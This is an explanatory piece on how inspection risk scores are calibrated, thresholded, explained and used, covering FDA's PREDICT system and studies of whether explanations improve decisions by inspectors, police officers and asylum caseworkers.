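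For SMOTE, the correction is only approximate, because the invented failures aren't quite like real ones. Liu tried it on models fitted to SMOTE data and found that it didn't help on average, and on one dataset it more than doubled the calibration error. But SMOTE had inflated the probabilities very little in those tests, so there was little to correct. The formula does much better in the food outlet study, where the inflation was large. It converts the middle group's scores of 48.1% to 60.3% into probabilities of 6.1% to 9.7%, which are still a little high but far closer to the observed rate of 5.2%.

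Balancing may not be worth this trouble. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without it on ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Some of the events were about as rare as food hygiene failures. For example, 7.4% of patients admitted with sepsis died. Balancing did not improve the ranking with any of the three methods, and it generally made the probabilities worse.

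Model builders can usually get what they want from balancing the training data by moving the cut-off instead. In the ovarian tumour study, a model fitted to the original data caught only about 30% of malignant tumours with a cut-off of 50%. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 19%, the share of tumours in the training data that were malignant, the model caught around 70%, about as many as the balanced models did.

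With a cut-off of 6.7%, the model Oldroyd and colleagues fitted to the original, unbalanced data found 66% of the non-compliant outlets, and 19% of the outlets it flagged were non-compliant. Their conclusion that prediction from these data was "not possible" therefore seems too strong. SMOTE did improve the ranking, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.80. That gain differs from the findings of the medical studies, so another regulator should test for it before copying the method.

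A builder who has already balanced the data can recalibrate the model by fitting a curve that converts each score into the rate observed at past inspections the model has not seen. This worked on all five of Liu's datasets, but Andersen and colleagues cite another team's simulations in which standard recalibration did not fully correct the problem. The table of predicted and observed rates will show whether recalibration has worked.

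Few researchers who balance their data seem to check calibration, meaning whether the predicted probabilities match observed rates. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the balancing method SMOTE, covers 71 empirical studies, none of which reports a measure of calibration. The same gap exists in inspection. The web app *Are you worried about your FDA inspection risk?* uses US Food and Drug Administration records to give firms a percentage for each of three inspection outcomes. Its page shows how often the predicted outcome was correct, but not whether the percentages match observed rates.

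The Food Standards Agency's public record of its hygiene tool has no calibration figures either, and doesn't state whether the developers balanced the data. If they did, and the base rate was 6.6%, the 59% probability of non-compliance for the café in the pilot example would really be about 9%. An officer might reasonably rearrange the week for a 59% probability but not for 9%.

### Where the cut-off comes from

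Whether a business is flagged depends on its score and on a cut-off that somebody has to choose. One common-sense way to set the cut-off is by the number of inspections the regulator can carry out. A council that can visit 100 of its 1,000 new businesses this quarter flags the 100 with the highest scores, so the cut-off is the hundredth-highest score. If an officer leaves and the council can manage only 60 visits, 40 businesses lose their flags although nothing in their kitchens has changed.

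A flag set this way means only that the business ranked near the top of this list this quarter. In an area where nearly all the kitchens are clean, a flagged business may be safer than an unflagged one in the next town. The absence of a flag also doesn't mean that a business is compliant. In the food outlet study, 957 of the 6,096 non-compliant outlets, or 16%, fell below the lower cut-off.

The other approach is to decide how many false alarms to accept for each true case. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues explain the arithmetic for medical treatment, and it carries over to inspection. Setting the cut-off at a probability t means accepting up to (1 − t) / t false alarms for each true case, so a cut-off of 10% means accepting up to nine wasted visits for each failing kitchen found. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated. With scores as inflated as those in the food outlet study,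 a 10% cut-off would mean accepting far more than nine wasted visits for each failing kitchen.

Oldroyd and colleagues chose the lower of their two cut-offs by treating a missed non-compliant outlet as 30 times as bad as a false alarm. That judgement is hard to call right or wrong. Lowering the cut-off from 60.3% to 48.1% also flags the outlets that score between the two, which means just over 100 more visits for every 1,000 outlets to find about six more that are non-compliant. Only 5.2% of this middle group were non-compliant, compared with 6.6% of all outlets, so the model flagged nearly 10,000 outlets as "non-compliant" that were less likely than average to be so.

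This is defensible if one accepts the penalty of 30, because the extra visits produce about 18 false alarms for each discovery. But it would surprise an officer, who would naturally assume a flagged business was worse than a typical one. When the researchers applied the same penalty to the model fitted to the original data, the cut-off dropped to 2.1% and the model flagged 83,494 of the 92,595 outlets. About 7% of those were non-compliant, so picking outlets at random would have worked almost as well.

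Cost and capacity can also conflict. The final model flags 29% of all outlets. A council with time to inspect only 10% would still have to choose among the flagged outlets, and its officers would need each outlet's score to do so.

### How people read a percentage

Even a calibrated probability can mislead a reader who doesn't know what it is a percentage of. Weather forecasts are a well-known example. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that phrase meant. The correct answer is that it rains on 30% of the days for which forecasters make this prediction. People in all four European cities judged this the least appropriate of the answers offered. The Europeans preferred the answer that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by the answer that it would rain in 30% of the area.

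Americans, who have had longer to get used to such forecasts, also often misunderstand them. *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*, a journalist's article, describes a study in which the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues questioned 450 college students. Joslyn said that only about half the population understands what a 20% chance of rain means. Some of the misunderstanding probably comes from the wording of the questions, since people choose the correct answer more often when it is phrased more naturally.

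The people who made these mistakes were students and passers-by, and inspectors may do better with a subject they know. But they could still misread "a 30% chance of non-compliance" in the same ways. They could wrongly take it to mean that the kitchen breaks 30% of the rules, that it is dirty on 30% of days, or that the problem will be fairly mild.

Gigerenzer and colleagues' remedy is to state the reference class, meaning the group of cases that the percentage refers to. For a hygiene score, the regulator could write:

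> Of every 100 newly registered takeaways with a score like this one, about 30 got a rating of 2 or lower at their first inspection.

Counts of this kind, which psychologists call natural frequencies, keep the base rate visible. A reader told that "the model has a sensitivity of 84%" still has to work out how many flags are false, and most won't. "Of 1,000 outlets, the model flags 290, and 56 of those are non-compliant" shows that 234 of the flags are false. To write that sentence honestly, the builders also have to check calibration first by finding out what happened at premises with that score.

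Words such as "high risk" are even easier to misread, because each officer has to guess what chance of failure they mean. If Oldroyd and colleagues had labelled their top group "high risk", 73% of the outlets with that label would have been compliant. An officer who took "high" to mean "more likely than not" would have been wrong about most of them. A regulator that wants to keep the word can print the figures beside it: "High: about 27 in 100 outlets in this band had a rating of 2 or lower, compared with 7 in 100 overall."

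## The factors behind a score

Two takeaways can both have a 35% chance of failing their next inspection for different reasons. One got a poor rating last time, while the other has a clean record but opens late, in a part of town where many kitchens do badly. An officer would prepare differently for the two visits but can't tell from the percentage which reasons apply.

A list of the model's most important factors overall won't help much to explain a single score, because it averages over all premises. In Chicago, the inspector's group was the most influential factor, but it would have made almost no difference to the score of a restaurant whose inspector cited violations at about the average rate. If one business in a hundred has had a recent complaint about rats, complaints will be near the bottom of the overall list, yet a complaint may be the main reason for that business's score.

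The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) produces both views for its newer models, which predict contaminated or spoiled food. *Needle in a Haystack*, a 2023 FDA slide deck, shows a dashboard of factors across all cases and a separate plot for each supply chain, such as tuna from one firm. The order of the factors differs from case to case, so an officer needs the plot for the case in hand. In this field, that plot counts as an explanation, meaning a statement of which factors raised or lowered one score and by how much.

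### Four forms of explanation

Suppose the first takeaway opens late too, and has also had a good visit since its poor rating. Depending on the software, the officer might see any of these (the figures are invented):

- Rules that fired: "Poor past rating. Takeaway. Opens late."
- Additive contributions: "Poor past rating +1.10, takeaway +0.50, opens late +0.20, recent good visit −0.20."
- Similar past cases: "Of the 50 past inspections most like this one, 18 ended in a failing rating."
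- A counterfactual: "If this business were not a takeaway, its score would be 25%."

In a rule-based system, a rule fires when its condition is met. The list of rules that fired accurately shows how the score was calculated, and an officer who disagrees with the score can point to the rule at fault. The list is much more useful if it includes the points for each rule. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a customs system of this kind for sea cargo. Every rule has a weight, and customs officials class the resulting scores as low, medium or high risk.

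Similar past cases have the advantage of being real businesses, some of which the officer may know. But somebody had to decide what "similar" means, and two takeaways with the same size and opening hours can have very different kitchens. The samples are also small, so 18 failures in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 49%. The officer still has to work out why those businesses failed.

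### A worked example

An additive explanation starts from an average and lists how far each factor moved the score away from it. For a yes/no outcome, the adding usually happens in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Probabilities don't add up well, since a few large contributions would take the total past 100%, but log-odds have no upper or lower limit. A base rate of 10% has log-odds of −2.20. For the takeaway, the sum goes like this:

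| | Contribution | Running total | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | −2.20 | 10% |
| Poor past rating | +1.10 | −1.10 | 25% |
| Business type | +0.50 | −0.60 | 35% |
| Opening hours | +0.20 | −0.40 | 40% |
| Recent good visit | −0.20 | −0.60 | 35% |

The last step converts the total back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^0.60) ≈ 0.35

The probability column depends on the order of the rows. The poor rating adds 15 percentage points in the table, where it comes first, but it would add 20 if it came last, taking the score from 15% to 35%. In either position, it multiplies the odds by e^1.10, or about 3. An officer would probably find "a poor past rating triples the odds" easier to use than "+1.10".

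The same table gives the counterfactuals. A counterfactual is usually the smallest change in the factors that would move the score across a cut-off. If the cut-off is 30%, removing the contribution of late opening is not enough, since the score only falls to 31%. Removing the contribution of business type takes it to 25%. This is no use as advice to the owner, who is not going to stop selling takeaway food, but it is a good check on the data. If the business is really a sit-down café and the database has it wrong, the flag disappears. (In a model built from trees, the software has to rerun the model with the changed factor, because subtracting one row may not give the right answer.)

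The contributions add up to the score even when the score is wrong. If the builders had balanced the training data and not corrected for it, the sum would start from 50% rather than 10%, and the same four contributions would give a score of 83%. An officer could notice the error if the screen showed the starting value.

### What the contributions depend on

In a logistic regression without interactions, a factor's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between this business's value and the average. Contributions are harder to calculate in tree models because the effect of one factor can depend on another. In the invented two-tree model from earlier, being a takeaway lowered the log-odds of compliance by 0.6, and opening late lowered them by another 0.3, but only for takeaways. The 0.3 reduction requires both factors, so there is no obvious way to divide it between them.

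Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divide it by averaging over the orders in which the factors could come. With two factors, A and B, the contribution of A is:

½ × (score with A − score with neither) + ½ × (score with both − score with B)

When the late-opening takeaway is compared with a hotel that closes early, each factor's contribution depends on which comes first. If business type comes first, it contributes −0.6 and late opening −0.3. If late opening comes first, it contributes nothing, because it has no effect on hotels, and business type contributes −0.9. The averages are −0.75 for business type and −0.15 for late opening, which still add up to −0.9. Ten factors have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software such as SHAP, which the FDA uses for its plots, relies on shortcuts.

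How much a factor contributes depends on which businesses are used for comparison. Business type counts heavily when a takeaway is compared with a hotel, but not at all when it is compared with other takeaways. In the worked example, an explanation that compared the business only with takeaways might start from −1.70, or 15%, leave out the 0.50 for business type and arrive at the same 35%. Both explanations are correct, but the officer needs to know which one is on the screen, because "business type: 0" could be misread as meaning that takeaways are no riskier than hotels.

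Contributions are harder to interpret when factors are correlated. Suppose that a poor past rating and a record of complaints always occur together, and that the model uses only the rating. To calculate a contribution, the software has to estimate the score without the rating. One method fills the gap with ratings from businesses in general. It gives the rating +1.10 and complaints 0. Another method uses ratings only from businesses that share the known facts, so a record of complaints is enough to infer the poor rating. It gives each factor +0.55, so the officer sees complaints as a reason for the score even though the model never used them.

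The credit each factor gets can also change when the builders refit the model. If two factors carry nearly the same information, small changes in the data can shift weight from one to the other. The main reason for a takeaway's score might then change from "past rating" to "complaints", even though the score is still 35% and nothing has changed in the kitchen. The builders can avoid this by adding related factors together and showing a single line, such as "inspection and complaint history: +1.10". This removes some detail that wasn't reliable.

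### Predictors and causes

A factor can predict failure without causing it. Staying open late may be associated with tired staff, high turnover or cramped premises, and the model predicts equally well whichever of these explains the link. If the owner starts closing at nine, the score will fall, even though closing earlier does nothing to fix a fridge that is too warm.

The direction of a factor's effect can be misleading too. British councils visit their highest-risk premises most often, so a model could easily learn that frequent inspections predict a poor rating. An officer who read "five visits in three years: +0.40" as a cause would wrongly conclude that inspections make hygiene worse.

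An explanation is therefore a poor checklist for a visit. It gives the reasons for the model's number, and some of these, such as an old temperature violation, may be worth following up on site, while others give an officer nothing to look for. No method of calculating contributions can separate the two, because all of them work on the fitted model rather than on kitchens. Finding out whether a factor causes failures needs evidence about what happens when somebody changes it, ideally from an experiment. (Whether seeing the reasons leads officers to better decisions is a separate question.)

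### Factors that describe the area

An officer can check most facts about a business. The menu shows whether it is a takeaway, the sign on the door gives the opening hours, and the council's files have the last rating. But census data, such as the proportion of residents born abroad, describe the street rather than the business, so nothing the officer sees in the kitchen could confirm or refute them.

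Area factors can make a large difference. Two otherwise identical takeaways might both come to −0.60 before the model adds area factors. If those factors add 0.40 for the first and subtract 0.40 for the second, the scores are 45% and 27%. A cut-off of 30% would then flag only the first, because of who lives nearby.

For imports, the rough equivalent is the country of origin. A later version of the FDA's *Needle in a Haystack* compares countries by the average predicted probability of a violation in their seafood, and suggests using the results to plan outreach. It also reports that the FDA had never sampled 35% of the supply chains its models predicted would break the rules. The models had no test results from these supply chains, so they had to base their predictions on other factors, such as the product, the firms involved or where the food came from.

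An area factor can make a score unfair by standing in for ethnicity or income. If residents' country of birth raises the score, as it may have done in the Food Standards Agency's tool, a careful owner in a migrant neighbourhood gets earlier visits than an equally careful owner elsewhere. Removing the census columns may not be enough, because the postcode, the type of cuisine and the area's average rating contain much of the same information.

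However, if kitchens in poorer areas really are worse, leaving the area out of the model means that people who eat there wait longer for an inspection. How much this matters depends partly on whether an early visit mostly burdens the owner or protects the customers. It also depends on whether the area factor reflects dirtier kitchens or, as it might in Chicago, stricter inspectors.

If a regulator uses area factors, it seems best to show them whenever they noticeably change a score, on a separate line marked as information about the area. Hiding them leaves the officer thinking the whole score is about the business. The line could also give the score without them, such as "45%, or 35% leaving out the area". The second figure is approximate, because a model fitted without area factors would give more weight to whatever is correlated with them. Showing the line may lead an officer to expect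 a dirty kitchen because of the neighbourhood, so a note beside it should state that the area information is not evidence about these premises.

### PREDICT, from shipment to reviewer

The FDA's import screening system, PREDICT (Predictive Risk-based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Targeting), was an early attempt to give officers reasons as well as scores. It screens all FDA-regulated goods arriving in the United States, including food, drugs and medical devices. The FDA physically examines only about 1% of imported food, according to GAO's *Imported Food Safety* (2016), so the agency relies heavily on the screening. PREDICT runs on rules that staff write and manage, and the FDA officially classifies it as not using AI.

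According to the FDA's privacy assessment of the system (2026), the rules draw on product codes and ingredients, country of origin, firms' registration and compliance histories, facility inspections, laboratory results, recalls, past refusals, and import alerts, which are standing warnings about particular products or firms. *Food Safety*, a 2009 GAO audit, adds intelligence about events such as natural disasters and disease outbreaks. It also notes that PREDICT would pick a small number of shipments at random.

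A shipment goes through these steps:

1. A customs broker submits the details electronically, with one "entry line" for each product.
2. PREDICT applies its rules to the line and looks up registrations and approvals in FDA databases. Several rules can fire at once, and together they produce a raw score.
3. The system turns the raw score into a percentile and compares it with a threshold for that type of product.
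4. If the line is below the threshold and has no other problem, the broker gets a "may proceed" message and no human looks at it. Otherwise it goes to an entry reviewer. A failed database lookup also sends it to a reviewer.
5. The reviewer can let the product in, ask for documents, or arrange an examination or a laboratory sample.

The account of the percentile comes from *Final Admissibility*, a poster by Parcover, Konduri and other FDA staff and contractors. The poster refers only to the agency's "current rules-based tool", which is evidently PREDICT. GAO, quoted by the trade news site Just Food, explains that the tool compares each line with all other lines of the same commodity over the past 30 days. A box of shrimp could therefore pass in March and another with the same raw score go to a reviewer in April, because lower-risk shrimp arrived in between. The rules that fired wouldn't explain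 the different outcomes, because they determine only the raw score.

The FDA's slide presentation *Predictive Risk-based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Targeting (PREDICT)* (2014) sets out the aim that anyone reviewing a line should get both the score and the reasons for it. Five years earlier, the FDA had told GAO that reviewers would be able to see the specific factors, such as a firm's history of violations, and should use PREDICT to supplement their professional judgement. It is less clear how much of this reviewers see now. The FDA lists "detailed scoring breakdowns" among PREDICT's data, but its separate assessment of the reviewers' software (FDA, 2026) mentions only "risk scores and indicators".

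### When a high score reflects paperwork

Some of the points in a PREDICT score are not directly related to the goods. The FDA warned importers and brokers in 2014 that missing or poor data would raise the scores of their later shipments. So a broker's mistyped product codes in March can raise the score of a good container in April.

Firms without a history also get higher scores, partly because a firm with a bad record can try to escape it by using another name. But GAO found that in 2009 the FDA had an average of three supposedly unique identifiers per firm, and 75 for one firm. A broker could create a new identifier by misspelling an address. A "new firm" might therefore be a new business, the result of a typing error, or an existing firm hiding its record, and these call for very different responses from the reviewer.

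Bad paperwork may still be a useful predictor, and the FDA's machine-learning team also treats missing or inconsistent data as a red flag. But the penalty gives brokers a reason to submit better data. The score is therefore partly a tool for improving the forms, and a reviewer shouldn't read it purely as an estimate of what is in the container.

According to the FDA's *Entry Screening Systems and Tools*, reviewers can ask the broker for more information, correct the entry and screen the line again. If the score drops after a reviewer corrects the product code, the wrong code was raising it. Almost no one else can notice such an error, because the FDA doesn't release scores to importers or brokers.

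*A Machine Learning Approach for Balancing Risk and Time*, a 2024 poster by Rajane, Bindewald and colleagues, describes a separate FDA model that directly predicts which brokers will fail an FDA check of their entry data. The model used data on 2,268 brokers and had an AUC of 0.81. Its factors include corrections by FDA staff and the percentile ranks of a rule-based score. If that score is PREDICT's, one data error could count twice, first as a correction and again through the higher score it caused, and an explanation would have to divide the error's effect between the two factors. The priority list also takes account of the time since the last check. In the poster's example, a broker with a predicted risk of 0.69 and five years since its last check ranks above one with a risk of 0.81 and two years, so an officer who saw only the order would misjudge which broker was riskier.

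### What the audits found

In a 2007 trial on seafood in Los Angeles, PREDICT nearly doubled the share of field examinations that found a violation, compared with the previous system, and raised the share for laboratory examinations by about a third. The violations were also more serious on average. The trial left out farmed seafood from China, about 30% of the volume, because an import alert already covered much of it. GAO later analysed data for 2012 to 2014 and found that food with higher scores was more likely to be in violation when examined.

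This is evidence that the ranking works, but not that each rule does. A system can rank well overall and still contain a rule that no longer predicts anything, and a reviewer would still see that rule as a reason for the score. The FDA's own 2013 evaluation produced 24 recommendations, including a process for testing rules. By 2016 the FDA had fully carried out 15, and GAO recommended that it set a timetable for the rest. In August 2017 the FDA reported that it expected to be able to test new rules on live data within a year. GAO closed its recommendation as implemented, although some of the work was unfinished and the FDA considered some of it obsolete.

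Using data from 2021, Parcover and colleagues reported that rules were still difficult to test before use and that there was no protocol for auditing them afterwards. Staff reviewed the thresholds once a year, and changes then had to wait for the directors responsible for each product type. If that is still true, the fact that a rule fired is a weaker reason than it sounds.

GAO's other recommendation was that the FDA document a process for finding and using open-source information, such as newspaper reports, which it was collecting for PREDICT case by case. In 2019 the FDA completed a procedure for passing such information on, but it expressly did not cover how staff gather the information, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. A reviewer who sees a foreign outbreak cited on screen can't assume that anyone looked systematically for outbreaks elsewhere.

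The share of lines that the system cleared automatically, without a reviewer, rose from 26% in 2014 to 62% in 2016, after customs introduced a new computer system. The total number of lines has also grown, from 58 million in 2024 to 75 million in 2025, according to an FDA news release about merging its five regional review teams into one in August 2025. (The FDA's assessment of the reviewers' software gives "more than 32 million" products a year, which may be an older figure.) The agency reported that processing became 66% faster within four months, but did not report whether reviewers still had time to read the reasons.

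The FDA may eventually rely more on learned models. Parcover and colleagues tested random forests on cosmetics, medical devices and dietary supplements, and the models beat the existing rules by an average of 10% to 26% on the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. The models were predicting officers' final decisions, which the officers made after seeing the rules' recommendations, so the comparison partly measures agreement with officers rather than success at finding bad goods. National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FDA named import screening among its intended uses of AI, with the outputs to inform staff rather than replace their expertise.

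The boosted-tree models in *Needle in a Haystack* are further along. The FDA compared their predictions with samples that staff had taken without seeing the predictions. Of the seafood samples flagged for decomposition, 11.3% were in violation, against 4.6% of all those tested. The figures for harmful microbes in food were 5.5% and 3.4%. The FDA has since shared predictions with field staff to help them choose what to sample. These models don't produce a list of rules that fired, so the reasons would have to come from the plots for individual supply chains. The FDA doesn't specify whether field staff get those plots too.

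## Whether explanations help officers decide

An explanation can help an officer understand a score, make the officer trust it, or lead the officer to a better decision, but it can do one of these without the others. In the case of the takeaway whose 35% score came mainly from a poor past rating, an officer understands the score if they know what event the 35% refers to and what would change it. They trust it if they are willing to act on it. Their decision is better if they find more serious problems, or find them sooner, than they would have without the explanation.

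Understanding a score sometimes makes an officer trust it less, for example when they notice that the poor rating belongs to the previous owner. Another officer may trust a score because the screen has a neat chart, without knowing what the bars mean. Researchers can measure trust with a short questionnaire, but to judge decisions they need a right answer to compare them with, which is probably why some studies of explanations measure only trust.

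### Following too much and following too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output when other evidence should have changed the decision. For example, an officer might leave a café at the bottom of the list because of its low score, despite two complaints that week. The opposite failure is unwarranted distrust, such as ignoring a useful model because it was wrong about one kitchen. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) describes appropriate reliance on AI in police work as avoiding both stubborn rejection and complacent acceptance.

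A single measure of trust can't distinguish these failures, because more trust cures one and worsens the other. Suppose an officer has two options and the computer suggests one of them. Write q for the share of suggestions that are right, a for the share of right suggestions the officer follows, and b for the share of wrong ones:

share of right decisions = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

Here are three versions of the same screen, with invented figures:

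| | Right suggestions followed (a) | Wrong suggestions followed (b) | Right decisions if 80% of suggestions are right | Right decisions if 40% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 68% | 64% |
| Explanation that only persuades | 80% | 50% | 74% | 62% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 85% | 15% | 85% | 85% |

The persuasive explanation makes the officer more willing to follow any suggestion, right or wrong. This improves decisions a little with the good model and makes them slightly worse with the poor one. If an explanation raises the officer's chances of following right and wrong suggestions by the same amount d, the share of right decisions changes by d × (2q − 1), where q is the share of suggestions that are right. The change is positive only if more than half of the suggestions are right. An officer who followed every suggestion from the good model would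 be right 80% of the time, and only the third screen helps the officer do better than that.

One inspection can't prove a probability wrong, so a wrong suggestion from a risk score has to mean one that the officer should not have followed, given what was known at the time. For example, a firm might rank high on the list because its score was based on another firm's inspection record.

### The Norwegian checklist study

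The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority has tried explanations in real inspections. *Creating Explainable Dynamic Checklists via Machine Learning to Ensure Decent Working Environment* (2023), by Flogard, Mengshoel and colleagues, describes a tool that suggests what to check at a workplace rather than which workplace to visit. Two of the four researchers worked for the authority.

Norwegian inspectors normally use one of 369 ready-made checklists. With the new tool, the inspector enters the municipality and the industry, and the model builds a checklist from 1,967 possible items, favouring those that similar workplaces have often failed. The model's data came from 59,989 past inspections. When the inspector has answered every item under a heading, the model updates its estimates and may suggest another item in a pop-up window.

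The tool gives two kinds of explanation. The first is the estimated probability of a violation for each item. The designers kept these probabilities off the main screen to avoid clutter, so an inspector had to save the checklist as a spreadsheet to see them. The second appears in the pop-up, which names the earlier answer that did most to prompt the new item.

To find that answer, the software estimates the chance of a violation on the new item from each of the inspector's answers separately. As an example with invented figures, suppose a hotel has no risk assessment and no written employment contracts, and the new item is about overtime pay. If the missing risk assessment alone gives a 40% chance of an overtime violation and the missing contracts alone give 25%, the pop-up names the risk assessment. If two answers tie, the software picks one at random, so the inspector may see only one of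 two equally good reasons.

Seven inspectors volunteered for the study. Between March and October 2022 they made 69 inspections with the tool and 171 with ordinary paper checklists:

| | Inspections with the tool | Violations per inspection: tool | Violations per inspection: ordinary | Items with a violation: tool | Items with a violation: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation and food | 33 | 9.03 | 7.50 | 53% | 42% |
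| Construction | 17 | 2.94 | 2.88 | 17% | 14% |
| Other industries | 19 | 3.53 | 2.78 | 22% | 15% |
| All | 69 | 6.02 | 3.70 | 35% | 15% |

Overall, inspectors found 63% more violations per inspection with the tool. But more than half of that difference comes from where they went. Hotels and restaurants, which have the most violations, made up nearly half of the inspections with the tool, and the averages imply that they made up only about 18% of the ordinary ones. If the ordinary inspections had covered the same mix of industries, they would have averaged:

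(33 × 7.50 + 17 × 2.88 + 19 × 2.78) / 69 ≈ 5.06

The increase from 5.06 to 6.02 is 19%. Flogard and colleagues recognise the problem and report the industries separately for that reason. (The 15% in the bottom row doesn't fit the rows above it. With the mix of industries that the averages imply, it should be about 19%.)

Even the smaller increase is uncertain. The researchers call the rise in accommodation and food, from 7.50 to 9.03, significant, but if the printed margins are standard errors, as they appear to be, the rise is only about 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a rise that large about one time in eight. The evidence is stronger for the share of items with a violation, which rose from 42% to 53%, or about three standard errors. Both calculations treat the inspections as independent, although only four people carried out all the inspections in accommodation and food.

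In construction, the inspectors found about as many violations as before, but with 17.5 items per checklist instead of 22.1. The tool seems to have suited that industry less well. Inspectors marked 31% of its construction items as "not relevant" or "not controlled", compared with 4% in accommodation and food.

With either kind of checklist, roughly 70% of violations in accommodation and food led to what the researchers call a reaction, presumably an order or warning. This offers some reassurance that the tool, which picks the items most likely to fail, was not simply finding more trivial faults.

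The tool did worse in the field than in tests on past data. After weighting the field results to match the industries in the authority's records, Flogard and colleagues found a violation on 24% of the tool's items, compared with 32% and 50% in two earlier tests on past inspections. The ordinary checklists did about the same in the field as on past data. In a doctoral thesis that includes this study, Flogard also covers models for choosing workplaces and checklists, and reports that even the best of them had limited accuracy.

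### Why the explanations can't take the credit

The inspectors mostly liked the tool. They reported finding violations they wouldn't normally have thought to look for, especially on the items the model added during the visit. They found the probabilities helpful for judging how confident the model was, and the reasons in the pop-ups useful for understanding how and why to use the extra items. But the checklists were harder to memorise because each was different, and they needed more attention during the visit. The extra violations also meant more casework afterwards.

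The inspectors also asked for an explanation of why certain items had been left off the list, which the tool didn't provide. The probabilities and pop-ups justify the items on the list, but an inspector worried about a missing item needs to know whether the model gave a violation a low probability, had little data on it, or left it out because the list was full. The same applies to a ranked list of premises, where a business near the bottom may surprise an officer more than one near the top.

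These results don't show that the explanations improved the inspections. Every inspection with the tool came with explanations, so the study has no group that used the new checklists without them, and a better choice of items could account for the whole gain. The inspectors' comments suggest that they felt they understood the tool, but the researchers didn't test their understanding or check whether anyone changed a decision after reading an explanation.

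The comparison between the tool and the ordinary checklists has weaknesses too. Inspectors chose which workplaces to visit in both groups, to avoid disrupting the authority's work. They could have taken the tool to places where they expected to find problems, without meaning to favour it. They were also volunteers who knew which checklist they were using, and they recorded the violations themselves. The researchers found no significant differences in the size or location of the workplaces, but the two groups could still have differed in how bad the workplaces were.

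A better design would need three groups: ordinary checklists, the model's checklists without explanations, and the model's checklists with them. Inspectors could still choose their own targets, as long as the software assigned the checklist at random after they had chosen. The difference between the last two groups would then be the effect of the explanations.

### Police officers and unexpected advice

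The best experiment with serving officials comes from policing. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just like I thought* (2023), sent an online survey to about 400 Dutch police officers, of whom 124 completed enough of it to be included. Each officer read up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. To help seal off the area, they chose between two locations, one of which a mock AI system recommended. The officers gave 294 responses in all.

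The researchers varied two things at random. One was whether the recommendation fitted officers' usual professional judgement, which they had established in interviews. Officers expect cash machine robbers to escape by motorway, for example, so a location near the motorway fitted and the other did not. The other was whether the system gave a reason, such as that robbery suspects often flee by motorway. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7:

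| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation went against officers' judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Recommendation fitted officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Advice that matched the officers' own judgement raised their trust by 0.38 points, about a third of a standard deviation. Explanations raised it by 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40, so explanations may have no effect or a modest one. On average, explanations seemed to help only where officers disagreed with the advice, but the researchers tested for this and found no significant difference.

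Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, meaning they favour information that supports what they already think. They write that officers "only trust" recommendations that match their own judgement. That is too strong, since average trust in recommendations that contradicted it was still above the middle of the scale.

It can also be rational for officers to trust advice less when it contradicts their own judgment. Suppose an officer and a system are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The system is then right in 94% of the cases where they agree, or 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), but in only half of those where they disagree. A sensible officer would therefore trust the system more when it agrees with them, and by a wider margin than the police officers in the experiment did. The experiment can't distinguish bias from good sense, because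 its scenarios had no correct answer.

The result is also stronger evidence about trust than about behaviour. Each extra point of trust in a recommendation was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of following it, so a gap of 0.38 points corresponds to only about 10% higher odds. Still, the result should worry anyone who expects a model to correct officers' blind spots, because an officer who follows a score only when it confirms their own view would make the same decisions without it.

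Officers may favour a prediction because of stereotypes as well as experience. Selten and colleagues cite experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who also found no sign of general automation bias but did find "selective adherence". Participants judging teachers' performance followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. In food inspection, an officer with a low opinion of a certain kind of restaurant might accept its high risk scores without question but query the same scores elsewhere. An explanation could make this worse if it cited the type of cuisine as a reason.

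Inspectors may still be prone to automation bias despite these findings. Researchers have documented it thoroughly in aviation and health care, where people have worked for years with systems that are nearly always right. The Dutch officers were seeing a mock system for the first time, and an officer who has found a score reliable for three years may be much less inclined to question it.

### Spotting wrong suggestions

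*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants decided whether to grant or refuse Dutch asylum and residence applications, in cases where the right decision was not in dispute. They decided without help, with a suggestion from a machine-learning model and its level of certainty, or with a suggestion from a set of written rules that they could inspect. The researchers made half of the suggestions wrong.

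The aim was to learn about government decision-makers, but nearly all the 60 participants were students on master's programmes geared towards public administration. Half of them counted as experienced, and for most this meant that they had once applied for a Dutch visa themselves. The table shows the average number of correct decisions out of 30:

| | No suggestion | Machine learning | Visible rules |
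|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| More experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Participants got an average of 1.15 more decisions right with the rules than with the machine-learning model, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Since half of the suggestions were wrong, the formula from earlier reduces to ½ × (1 + a − b), which lets us work out a − b, the gap between the shares of right and wrong suggestions that people followed. That gap was about 64 percentage points with machine learning and 72 with the rules, so participants who could see the reasoning were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad.

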